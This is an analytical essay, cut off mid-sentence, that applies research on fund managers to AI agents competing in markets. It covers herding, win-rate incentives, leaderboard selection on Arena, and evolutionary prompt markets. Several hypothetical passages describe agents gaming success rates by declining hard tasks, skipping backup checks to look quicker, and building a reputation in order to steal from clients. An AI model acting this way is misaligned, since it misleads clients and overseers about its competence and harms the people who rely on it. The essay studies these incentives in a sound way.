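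### Why failing with others is safer than failing alone

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains how copying others can protect a manager's reputation. In their model, able managers receive useful information and the others receive noise, and no manager knows which kind they are. Able managers tend to act alike because they tend to receive the same information. If two managers make the same mistake, an observer may conclude that both were well informed and that nobody could have foreseen the outcome. A manager who is wrong while others are right seems to have acted on noise.

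A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. They all see the same forecast, which is right 70% of the time. Each of the others makes a separate guess, which is right 50% of the time. An observer watches managers A and B, who both act on what they see, and works out how likely it is that A is able:

| Manager A | Manager B | Chance that A is able |
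|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 53% |
| Right | Wrong | 47% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% |

A shared failure happens 21.25% of the time, and A is able in 53% of those cases (11.25/21.25). A fails alone 18.75% of the time, and is able in only 20% of those cases (3.75/18.75). In this example, failing together is even better for A's reputation than succeeding alone. John Maynard Keynes made much the same point about investors in 1936, writing that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

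A has a reason to copy B only because able managers see the same information. If their forecasts were unrelated, the chance that A is able would be 58% after A succeeds and 38% after A fails, whatever B's result. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, where able managers see the same information, a manager who moves second copies the first even when their own information favors a different choice.

Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison looked for this kind of pressure in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999). Fund companies relied more on recent returns when deciding whether to replace young managers than older ones, presumably because they were still learning how good the young managers were. Chevalier and Ellison also found signs that young managers were more likely to be dismissed for holding unconventional portfolios. Young managers held more conventional portfolios and took less of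 the risk that comes from a manager's own choices rather than from market movements.

Fear of losing clients may also explain when closet indexing increases. Petajisto found that funds moved closer to their indexes in volatile markets and after share prices had fallen. Clients who are already losing money may be less forgiving of a fund that does worse than the index. But part of the pattern could come from the limits many managers have on tracking error. When share prices diverge more, these managers have to shrink their bets to stay within their limits.

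### When the better method costs an agent clients

AI agents could face the same problem. Suppose an agent can do a job by the usual method, which succeeds 50% of the time, or by an unusual one, which succeeds 55% of the time. All its rivals use the usual method. When that method fails, it fails for everyone, and the client has a 5% chance of leaving. When the unusual method fails, the agent fails alone, and the client has a 30% chance of leaving.

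With the usual method, the agent loses the client with probability $0.50 \times 0.05 = 0.025$. With the unusual one, the probability is $0.45 \times 0.30 = 0.135$. The better method therefore costs the agent an extra 0.11 clients per job on average. If a lone success wins a new client with probability $g$, and a success with the usual method wins nobody, the unusual method pays only if

$$0.55\,g > 0.11$$

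so $g$ must be above 0.20. If lone successes attracted no new clients at all, the unusual method would have to succeed about 92% of the time before it paid the agent to use it.

The client wants the method that works more often but rewards the agent for using the other one. If the client were equally likely to leave after a failure with either method, the agent would lose fewer clients with the unusual method, because it fails less often.

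A shared failure protects an agent only if the client knows that the other agents failed too. Fund clients can look this up, since every fund publishes its return. Someone who uses a single coding agent usually doesn't know whether another would have succeeded. The protection is more likely to matter when a well-known model has a fault that makes the news, or when a firm runs several agents side by side.

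A shared failure is also weaker evidence that a task was too hard when the agents are alike. If five agents run on the same model, one flaw could explain all five failures.

The person who picks the agent may also want protection from blame. An employee who chooses an obscure agent for the firm is much like a fund manager with an unusual portfolio. If the agent fails, colleagues will ask why the employee didn't buy the one everybody else uses. This is an inference from the fund research, but if it is right, agent companies have another reason to resemble the market leader.

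### Why win rates can make AI models more alike

Developers can also end up with similar products when none of them fears being the only one to fail. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows how this can happen when developers compete on win rate, which is how often users pick a model's answer over its rivals'.

In their model, users have several types of task, and each AI model $m$ has a value $v_{m,t}$ on task $t$. Users tend to choose the better model but make mistakes, especially when two models are close. The probability that a user picks model $m$ is

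$$p_{m,t} = \frac{e^{v_{m,t}/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{v_{k,t}/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how noisy the choice is. When $\beta$ is close to zero, users nearly always pick the best model, and when it is very large they choose almost at random.

When users choose noisily, improving a worse model can lower the average value they get. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a user has two models, one worth 5 and one worth 1. The user picks the worse one only 2% of the time and gets an average value of 4.93. If the worse model improves from 1 to 4, the user picks it 27% of the time, and the average value falls to 4.73. The average falls because users more often mistake the improved model for the best one, although it is still worse.

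Now suppose that there are two tasks and an existing model is worth 5 on both. A new developer has 12 units of value to divide between the tasks, for instance by collecting more training data for one or the other. The developer could spread the effort evenly or put all of it into one task:

| New model's value on the two tasks | Win rate | Average value to users | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
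| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Users do much better with the specialist, because they can use it for one task and keep the old model for the other. But the generalist has the higher win rate, so if a developer wants its model to be picked often, it will build a second generalist. A win counts the same whether the model is slightly or far better than its rival, so once a model wins most of the time on one task, improving further on that task adds almost nothing to its win rate.

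Weak newcomers are an exception. A new model with only 8 units has a win rate of 27% if it puts 4 into each task, and 48% if it specialises. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a sufficiently strong newcomer always spreads its effort so that its win rate is the same on every task. They also prove that a sufficiently weak one never does this when the existing models are equally good at all tasks.

They also consider two existing models whose developers can each make a small improvement. Improving on a task raises a model's win rate there by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)/\beta$, where $p$ is its current win rate on that task. One model's $p$ is the other's $1-p$, so the gain is the same for both, and both developers work on the task where the models are most evenly matched. Users would gain more if the developers worked on different tasks.

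As a remedy, Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the probability that users pick a model by the value of its answer, $p_{m,t} \times v_{m,t}$. In the table above, this favours the specialist. They prove that whenever a strong newcomer would maximise its win rate by spreading its effort, users are better off if the developer maximises the weighted win rate instead. When two existing models make small improvements, the weighted version can serve users worse than the plain win rate only if one model is so far behind on both tasks that any improvement in it would harm users by confusing them. In simulations with scores from an older test of chatbots on 13 kinds of task, the weighted version did no worse than the plain win rate for any pair of models.

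The weighted win rate requires a rating of each answer's quality, but leaderboards have users compare answers because people are poor at putting a number on quality. If most users gave 4 or 5 stars to everything, as they do on many review sites, the weighted win rate would be nearly the same as the ordinary one. It also doesn't reward a model for declining a task it does badly, since a worthless answer and no answer both score zero.

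The model shows which products a win rate rewards, but it doesn't show that developers have responded by building them. It also assumes that a developer has a fixed amount of quality to distribute, whereas a better foundation model often improves performance on many tasks at once. AI models may also be alike for other reasons, such as similar training data.

### When trying something new hurts the record

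An agent sometimes has to try methods that may turn out worse in order to find better ones. Computer scientists call this exploration. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) studied whether firms still explore when users choose between them by reputation.

In the model, two firms have the same options for serving a user, such as different ways of ranking search results, and don't know how often each option succeeds. Users arrive one at a time and choose a firm, which learns only from the users it serves. A "greedy" firm always uses the option that looks best so far, while an exploring firm sometimes tries others. Without competition, greedy methods do badly on many problems because they can settle on a mediocre option and never discover a better one.

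Aridor and colleagues prove that if users always pick the firm they expect to serve them better, being greedy is the best strategy whatever the other firm does. As soon as one firm explores, the next user can expect slightly worse service from it and goes to the greedy firm. Every later user does the same, so the exploring firm never gets the users it would need to benefit from what it learned. The proof assumes that users know which method each firm uses.

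They also ran simulations in which users know only each firm's reputation, the average of its last 100 results. Each firm had ten options and first served some users without competition, as a warm-up. The two firms then competed for 2,000 users. On problems where the options differed widely in quality, an exploring firm competing against a greedy one won 31% of the users after a warm-up of 20 users and 72% after a warm-up of 250. With the short warm-up, every user went to the same firm in at least half of the runs.

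Exploration did better in several other cases:

- When one option succeeded 70% of the time and the other nine 50%, the exploring firm won 68% of users even after the short warm-up.
- When 10% of users picked a firm at random, the exploring firm had won only 43% of users after 2,000 had arrived but 76% after 10,000. Without random users it stayed at about 30%.
- When one firm had the market to itself for the first 200 users, exploring was its best strategy. A newcomer then won at most 12% of the users on problems with widely differing options.

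In each case, the exploring firm either learned quickly or had users it couldn't lose while learning. A greedy firm doesn't deliberately copy its rival, but in the version with informed users, both firms start with the same beliefs and therefore the same option, and neither has a reason to look for another.

AI developers are better off than the firms in this model because they can experiment in private. A developer can run a new method on thousands of test tasks before any client sees a result, so a poor result uses computing power but doesn't hurt the developer's reputation. Developers still face the problem with anything they can learn only from real clients, such as whether a new way of asking questions annoys people.

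### What closet indexing would look like in an AI agent

The closest equivalent of the index is a cheap, general-purpose model that anyone can use. An agent would resemble a closet indexer if its company charged a premium for nearly the same results. Suppose the general-purpose model costs $20 a month and the agent $100, and a user gives each the same 100 tasks. If the results are equally good on 90 of them, the user is paying the extra $80 for the other 10, or $8 per task. As with funds, the similarity itself does no harm, and a user who paid $25 for this agent might be happy with it.

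The evidence that AI agent companies sell a disguised default at a premium is indirect. Many of them adapt other firms' models, so the conditions for it exist, and Arena's harness tests show that a more expensive set-up doesn't always do better work. But those tests compared running costs, and they don't show that any company does this. Adapting another firm's model can also improve it a lot, since instructions and tools strongly affect results. Users can check whether an agent is better than the cheap default by comparing the two before paying.

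An agent could also play safe by declining hard tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and clients offer each of them 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. One accepts everything and completes 78, for a success rate of 78%. The other declines the hard tasks and completes 63, for a success rate of 90%. A client who looks only at success rates would choose the second agent, even though it completed 15 fewer tasks.

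Agents can decline hard tasks only where they or their developers choose which jobs to take, which rules out Arena. Most benchmarks reward guessing, so they encourage agents to attempt tasks they should decline. Declining hard tasks is therefore more likely to help an agent get chosen on open marketplaces that report success rates without showing how many jobs it turned down or how hard they were. This is an inference from how the scores work, not an observation of agents' behavior.

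### Who takes risks and who conforms

Conformity and risk-taking are not exact opposites. If every manager buys the same technology shares, they all take a large risk, but none of them can fall far behind the others. What matters for an agent or fund that clients compare with its rivals is how much its results differ from theirs. For two funds whose returns have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the difference is

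$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 18%, the returns of two unrelated funds differ by about 25 percentage points in a typical year. If one fund copies the other so closely that their returns have a correlation of 0.98, the difference shrinks to 3.6 points, although each fund is as volatile as before. A manager with more to gain than to lose from standing out has reason to make this difference large, while one with more to lose has reason to keep it small.

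Whether a fund or agent gains by doing what others do depends partly on its rank. One just below the top may win many clients by moving up, so it gains from being different. One already in the lead gains by matching its rivals, as in Staněk's simulated investment contest. Real funds fit this pattern less neatly. Cremers and colleagues found that managers with better past results had a higher active share, meaning their holdings differed more from their benchmark. Some of these managers may have succeeded because they were different, and skilled managers may have more ideas worth acting on.

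Age seems to have opposite effects on funds and their managers. Young funds took more risk in Huang and colleagues' study, and Danieli and colleagues found that they were less likely than older funds to stay close to their index. Young managers, however, hold more conventional portfolios. Young funds have few clients to lose and many to gain, whereas young managers could lose their jobs and have no long record to fall back on.

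In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained simple AI models to predict whether fund managers would buy, sell or hold each share, and the predictions were right 71% of the time. Managers with long careers were easier to predict, and the most predictable managers did worse than their peers. These results don't necessarily contradict the point above, because the models learned from each manager's own past trades, and a manager can be predictable without resembling anyone else. The study is better evidence that experienced managers settle into routines than that they do what others do.

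A new AI agent can be in either position. If it has no clients, it is like a young fund and loses nothing when an unusual method fails. In the earlier example, suppose that all of an agent's clients see the same result. An agent with 1,000 clients would benefit from the unusual method only if a lone success brought in more than 200 new clients, while an agent with no clients would benefit if it brought in any. But a new agent on trial with one large client is more like a young manager. If that client would leave after a lone failure with probability 0.60 instead of 0.30, the agent would benefit from the unusual method only if a lone success won a comparable client with probability above 0.45 instead of 0.20.

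The danger of being dropped therefore explains more than age does. It also explains why the established firm in *Competing Bandits* explores while it has the market to itself and users can't switch. The newcomer in that model avoids exploration because users compare it with a good rival from the start. They also judge it by an average of many results, so one spectacular success wouldn't help it much. An assistant bundled with an office suite is in a similar position to the established firm. Because its users will stay anyway, its developer risks little by trying unusual methods but also has less to gain from them.

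## How can an agent get a good record without being competent?

An agent's record can make it look much more competent than it is. The agent may use methods that fail too rarely for the failures to appear in a short record. Its developer may test many versions and publish only the luckiest one. Or an agent may earn a good record honestly and then exploit the trust it brings.

### Losses too rare to show

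An agent can get a good record without being competent by taking on tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. For example, a method that gains 1 on 98% of tasks and loses 60 on the other 2% loses 0.22 per task on average (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60), but it has a 55% chance of getting through 30 tasks without a loss (0.98³⁰).

Suppose 100 agents that use this method are ranked together with 100 careful agents that gain 0.5 on every task. After 30 tasks each, about 55 of the risky agents have had no losses, and they fill the top 55 places. A user who hires one of these 55 for another 30 tasks would lose 6.6 on average, while a careful agent would gain 15. The method would break even if it failed once in 61 tasks. Ruling out a failure rate higher than that with 95% confidence takes 182 tasks in a row without a failure.

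A fund manager can get the same pattern of results by selling options that pay the buyer only if share prices fall a long way. In most months prices don't fall that far, and the manager keeps what the buyers paid. In February 2018, LJM Preservation and Growth, an American mutual fund that sold options, lost about 80% of its value in two days.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young worked out how closely an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one this way in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010). The unskilled manager keeps the clients' money in safe government bonds and uses it to back a fair bet. To beat the safe return by a fraction $x$, the bet must multiply the fund by $1+x$ if it succeeds and may lose everything if it fails. A fair bet neither gains nor loses on average, so it succeeds with probability

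$$p = \frac{1}{1+x}$$

To match a skilled manager who beats the safe return by 4% a year, the imitator needs a bet each year that succeeds 96% of the time. The chance that the bet succeeds ten years in a row is 1/1.04¹⁰, or 68%. Until it fails, the two managers have identical records and earn identical fees.

### Why fees can't separate the two managers

One remedy is to make managers pay for losses. Clients would need a deposit from the manager in advance, because a manager whose fund has collapsed may have no money left.

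If the manager of a $100 million fund earns a fifth of any return above the safe rate, a skilled manager who beats that rate by 10% earns $2 million. An imitator has a 91% chance of earning the same $2 million and a 9% chance of losing the fund. To reduce the imitator's expected profit to zero, managers would have to put up a $20 million deposit that they forfeit if they lose the fund.

The deposit earns only the safe rate while the clients hold it. If the skilled manager invested that $20 million privately, he or she would earn an extra 10%, or $2 million, as much as the whole fee. So the deposit that keeps out the imitator also leaves the skilled manager with no reason to work for clients.

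Foster and Young prove that if fund managers don't mind risk, any contract that depends only on past returns and deters the unskilled ones also deters the skilled ones. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses doesn't fix this unless clients can also see what the manager holds.

Skilled agents may also be tempted to make their records look better than they should. In the model in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, skilled managers sometimes give up profitable trades for ones that lose money on average but make them look more skilled for a while. They do this best by taking hidden tail risk, and the temptation is greater when they can apply their skill to larger sums. AI agents can take on more work without doing it less well, so a reputation for competence may be even more valuable to them.

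### Scores that reward hidden risk

Investors often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. A high ratio is meant to show that the fund earned its return without much risk. But an agent that gained 1 on each of 30 tasks has no volatility, so its measured ratio is infinite, even though the true ratio of its method is −0.03.

Anyone judged by a measure has a reason to game it, as Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues note in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2002). *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002), by the same economists, derives the combination of options that gives the highest expected Sharpe ratio. A manager can also raise the ratio by taking less risk after a lucky start, which protects the good average, or more risk after a bad one, which gives the later results more weight.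 Neither method requires knowing which shares will do well. The published version of the first paper (2007) reports that such gaming can greatly affect popular measures even when trading is expensive.

Goetzmann and colleagues propose a measure that a manager without special knowledge can't expect to improve by trading:

$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

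Here $r_t$ is the fund's return in period $t$, $r_{f,t}$ is the safe return, $T$ is the number of periods and $\Delta t$ is the length of each period in years. The number $\rho$ sets how heavily losses count. If $\rho$ is 3 and the safe return is zero, a fund that gains 2% in each of eleven months and loses 20% in the twelfth scores −6.7% a year, although its average monthly return is slightly positive.

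But if the bad month hasn't happened yet, the same fund scores +23.8%. The measure stops managers from raising their score on average, but some will still have clean records by luck, and no formula that uses only past results can count a loss that hasn't occurred.

### Skipping a check that nearly always passes

An AI agent could take similar risks by skipping precautions. For example, a careful agent checks that a working backup exists before it deletes old records from a company's database. The check takes a few minutes and almost always passes. An agent that skips the check finishes sooner, costs less and succeeds just as often, until it deletes records from a database that has no working backup.

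The claim that users reward such shortcuts is inferred from the fund research, and the comparison is inexact. A popular agent may do thousands of tasks a day. If its clients report failures to one place, a 2% failure rate will show up within hours, so only much rarer failures can stay hidden for long. The agent can also log every command, so a client could see whether it had checked for a backup, whereas fund clients see their manager's holdings only a few times a year.

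An agent's failures are easier to hide than an investment fund's. A fund's loss appears in its price the same day, but a security hole in an agent's code may go unnoticed for months. By then the user may have switched agents or forgotten which one wrote the code, in which case the failure never enters any agent's record.

### Opening only the funds that did well

A fund company can produce an impressive record by running several funds and showing clients only the best. In a practice called incubation, it starts small funds with its own money and runs them privately, often for a few years. It then opens some to the public and closes the rest.

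The winner's curse then inflates the record of the best fund. If $N$ funds are equally good and their measured returns follow a bell curve, the best one can be expected to exceed its true level by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

standard errors, where $\varphi$ is the height of a standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the share of it below $x$. (A standard error is the typical size of the noise in a score.)

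| Number of equally good funds or agents | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk. They attracted more money when they opened to the public, but their performance advantage then disappeared.

Evans (2009), in *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, traced closed funds through their regulatory filings to see how companies choose which funds to open. The funds that companies opened had beaten the ones they closed by more than 13 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant once Evans adjusted for risk. Companies therefore seem to have chosen by raw return, which depends heavily on whether a fund's type of investment happened to do well. Choosing this way suits clients who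 reward gains from a booming industry almost as strongly as skill.

Gibson and Finke (2014), in *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, examined 1,698 American share funds and counted 23% as incubated. These funds' average monthly return fell from 0.55% during incubation to 0.37% afterwards, while their average size grew from $18 million to $89 million. The two return figures cover different months and aren't adjusted for the market, so they are weaker evidence than Evans's. Gibson and Finke also found that incubated funds attracted more money if their returns included a few very high months. A company that plans to show only its best fund has a reason to fill all its funds with risky shares, because the excess in the table is proportional to how much the results vary.

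Luck may not explain the whole drop. According to *Star Creation*, a legal critique of incubation, some companies subsidise these funds and stop once the public can buy them. For example, a company might pay a fund's expenses while the fund builds its record.

In *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, Shirley and Stark (2016) found that many of the funds that companies opened to the public had done badly in incubation. These funds tended to be in categories that were attracting a lot of money, so the company could expect clients even without a good record. Shirley and Stark also note that the American regulator lets companies advertise returns from incubation without reporting the funds they closed.

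### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers can do much the same with versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Arena's leaderboard using records of two million comparisons. Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names, see the scores and withdraw the models they didn't want to publish. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the conference version of the paper, the developer with 27 versions then published one, which took second place.

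Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. To test the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

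The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, a developer who tested 20 equally good versions could expect the highest score to be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently. Its summary of the results gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

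### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

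Arena also objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was not meaningful. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still gains from the noise.

A stronger point in Arena's favour is that versions often differ in quality, and testing helps developers find the best one. If the true quality of 20 versions has a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise does too, the best score will be about 26 points above the average. About half of that gap reflects true quality, so users get a better model, though its score overstates how good it is.

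New votes also reduce the error. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 11 points from the first 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after another 30,000. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, the released model's score would be labeled provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

The rules have since become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in its version of 30 April 2026, applies the label to any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, however many versions the developer tested. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, a number the rules don't specify. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule. Both still let developers test several versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues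 had asked for a limit, for example three versions at a time, and for every score to be published. Without either measure, users still can't tell whether a new model's score is the best of two or of thirty.

The rules also cover cases where the model with the good score isn't the one users get. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta's ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A developer that wants a score to appear before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

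Private testing also helps developers by showing them what Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure what would happen on the live leaderboard. Still, the result shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

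On an open marketplace, a developer could get an agent a good record without the operator's help by listing 20 copies of an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, letting each do ten jobs, and deleting all but the best. The chance that at least one copy would have a perfect record is 90%, compared with 11% for a single agent.

### Exploiting a good reputation

An accurate record can also mislead clients if the agent changes its behaviour once they trust it. Gatta and colleagues model an agent's choice between earning honest fees and stealing once. The agent's reputation score and the score's maturity (how much evidence supports it) both run from 0 to 1, and a good score attracts more business if it rests on a long record.

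When an agent works honestly, its score moves slightly towards the client's latest rating. Its maturity rises or falls depending on how much business it does. After cheating, the agent either keeps its identity and a damaged score or takes a new identity and starts again with almost no record.

The comparison is simplest if reputation changes so slowly that the amount of business stays about the same. Let $v$ be the money entrusted per period, $f$ the fee as a share of it, and $g$ the share an agent can keep by cheating. Starting again costs $c$ and gives the agent a new identity worth $V_{\text{new}}$. A payment one period later is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of a payment now. Honest work is then worth

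$$\frac{f\,v}{1-\delta}$$

and cheating is worth

$$g\,v - c + \delta\,V_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent charges 2% and could steal half of what it handles. It values next period's income at 95% of this period's. If it cheats, it must spend $500 on a new identity and restart with $100 of business per period. With $1,000 of business per period, honest work is worth $400 to the agent and cheating is worth only $38. With $10,000, honest work is worth $4,000 and cheating $4,538. The agent is therefore trustworthy only until its business exceeds $4,620 per period, when cheating becomes more profitable.

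Every extra $1,000 of business adds $400 to the value of staying honest but $500 to what the agent can steal, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive here. If the agent valued next period's income at 98%, the extra value of staying honest would be $1,000, and a better reputation would make cheating less attractive. In general, with reputation changing this slowly, the temptation grows with reputation if

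$$g > \frac{f}{1-\delta}$$

In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, this rule fails when reputation changes quickly. More reputation can then increase the temptation at some levels and reduce it at others.

An agent can cheat and keep a good record if one bad rating barely lowers its score. If a bad rating moves the score 5% of the way to zero, an agent with a score of 0.95 still has about 0.90 after stealing from a client, and it keeps its long history. An agent that has to start again loses much more. In the simulations, forcing a new start generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. But this punishment is weak where a new identity can attract clients quickly.

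### Why stakes also cost honest agents

A marketplace can require a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example with $10,000 of business, a 20% stake ($2,000) reduces the gain from stealing from $5,000 to $3,000. If the deposited money could have earned 1% per period elsewhere, the stake costs the agent $20 per period, a tenth of its fee. Honest work is now worth $3,600 and cheating $2,534, so the agent stays honest. But an agent that would never have cheated also loses a tenth of its income.

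A stake can work here because the agent forfeits it for stealing, but the marketplace must be able to prove that the agent cheated. If it took the stake after every bad result, it would also punish honest agents for hard tasks and bad luck. Foster and Young found a more severe form of this difficulty with fund managers' deposits, where returns are the only evidence for distinguishing skill from luck.

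Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger stake leads honest agents to spend less on quality, because extra business becomes less profitable. They recommend a stake just large enough to prevent cheating, or one that earns interest while the marketplace holds it. Their assumptions rule out a stake that costs an agent more than its fee. Such a stake would make honest work lose money and might encourage cheating.

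Even without a stake, an honest agent puts in less effort as its score rises, because further improvement brings in less new business. It puts in more effort as its record gets longer, because clients then respond more strongly to a good score. So an agent with a very high score from only a few jobs has the least reason to keep working hard.

### How funds leave a bad record behind

American mutual funds offer little opportunity for theft, because a separate custodian, usually a bank, holds the assets. But fund companies can discard a bad record by closing a fund or merging it into another, and Evans (2009) found that they were more likely to do this to funds with low returns. Clients' money also followed the fund's record much more than its manager's, so a manager can leave a poor record behind by moving to a new fund.

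Hedge funds, private funds for wealthy clients and institutions, can give managers a stronger reason to start again. Many charge a performance fee only when the fund is above its previous peak. After a 40% loss, the fund must gain 67% before its manager can earn that fee again, whereas the manager of a new fund can earn it from the first gain. John Meriwether, whose hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, opened another the following year. Clients knew who he was, so being known doesn't always stop a manager from starting again.

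An AI agent listed under an anonymous address is easier to replace than a fund manager, and it may control its clients' money directly. The danger of cheating is smaller with an agent from a large company, which clients can sue and whose name they will remember. Gatta and colleagues' model shows when cheating would be profitable, but it is not evidence that agents have cheated. Identities are cheap on ERC-8004, but most agents there have too little business to make cheating worthwhile.

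### Which of these need intent?

Agents with a hidden risk of rare, large losses can become more common without anyone wanting it. Suppose half the agents on a market check that a client's database has a backup and half don't, and that an agent that skips the check destroys a database once in 1,000 tasks. Each client gives an agent 30 tasks a month and drops it after such a loss. When there is no such loss, clients keep 96% of the agents that skip the check each month, because they are quicker, and 90% of those that do it. If developers replace the dropped agents with copies of the ones clients kept, agents that skip the check make up 70% of the market after two years. If skipping it saves $10 a task and a lost database costs $50,000, clients have an average net loss of $40 on each task these agents do.

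A developer can choose the luckiest version of an agent without intending to deceive anyone, because they may sincerely believe that the version with the highest score is the best one. The same effect can occur across companies. If 20 companies each release one equally good agent, users will hear mostly about the one that got lucky. Luck inflates the winning score even when nobody deliberately hides the others.

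Building a reputation in order to abuse the trust it earns requires a plan, but the plan may be the owner's, in which case the agent only has to follow instructions. Selection could still spread this behaviour once it exists, if people copied the most profitable agents without knowing where the profits came from.

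## What do AI agents do when markets select among them?

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI agents compete for jobs, customers or money in simulated markets. These experiments help check whether, as the fund research suggests, choosing by results can encourage gambling, make competitors more alike, send most of the work to a few of them, and worsen whatever clients don't see. The experiments give good evidence about concentration and hidden quality, but very little about gambling or conformity.

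### How a population changes when no agent does

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market in which individual agents could not adapt. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

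Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but every token of output cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" for a replacement agent.

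No agent knew how payment worked, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could try to earn more. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either. Each agent's prompt stayed the same for as long as the agent survived. The population changed only because some prompts lasted longer and left more copies, which is enough to meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral version that had no payments:

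| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

When agents are fined for wrong answers, an agent that is right with probability $p$ earns $100 - 500(1-p)$ per round on average, so it loses money unless it is right more than 80% of the time. At the starting accuracy of 37%, an agent lost 215 per round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. Prompts that asked for step-by-step working and double-checking became more common. When tokens cost money, any answer longer than 100 tokens made a loss, and the surviving prompts had lines such as "You are a silent calculator". The model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working, so accuracy fell sharply even though it did not affect earnings. Across all 1,751 agents,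 accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82.

The neutral version shows what rewriting does by itself. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and copied randomly chosen survivors, so an agent's success did not affect whether it survived or was copied. Accuracy still rose to 67%. With ten runs the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but Claude may well tend to add advice about care and rigour whenever it rewrites a prompt. The fairest measure of selection's effect is therefore the gap between each market and the neutral version in the last round. By this measure, fines raised accuracy by 27 points rather than 57, and token charges lowered it by 57 points rather than 27. The longer answers in the market with fines could be due to rewriting alone.

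The program also ignored the length of an agent's record when it chose parents. With fines, a newcomer that had answered its only question correctly ranked the same as an agent that had answered twenty correctly. Selection still worked, probably because the prompts differed far more in quality than the skills tested by Zeng and colleagues did.

### Quality that nobody pays for

The token market supports the prediction that agents get worse in ways clients don't reward, but its failures were easy to notice. Nine out of ten answers were wrong, and anyone could have checked them with a calculator. An agent that skips a backup check and fails once in 1,000 tasks would be harder to notice. One run of this experiment contains 500 answers, so a failure that rare would appear in only about 40% of runs. None of the experiments tested whether selection favours agents with such rare failures.

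Most real clients catch some mistakes. Suppose the market charged for tokens and also took 500 for every error a client noticed. On the final averages, a careful agent would use 443 tokens and be wrong 6% of the time, and a terse one would use 160 tokens and be wrong 90% of the time. If clients notice a share $q$ of errors, the careful agent does better when

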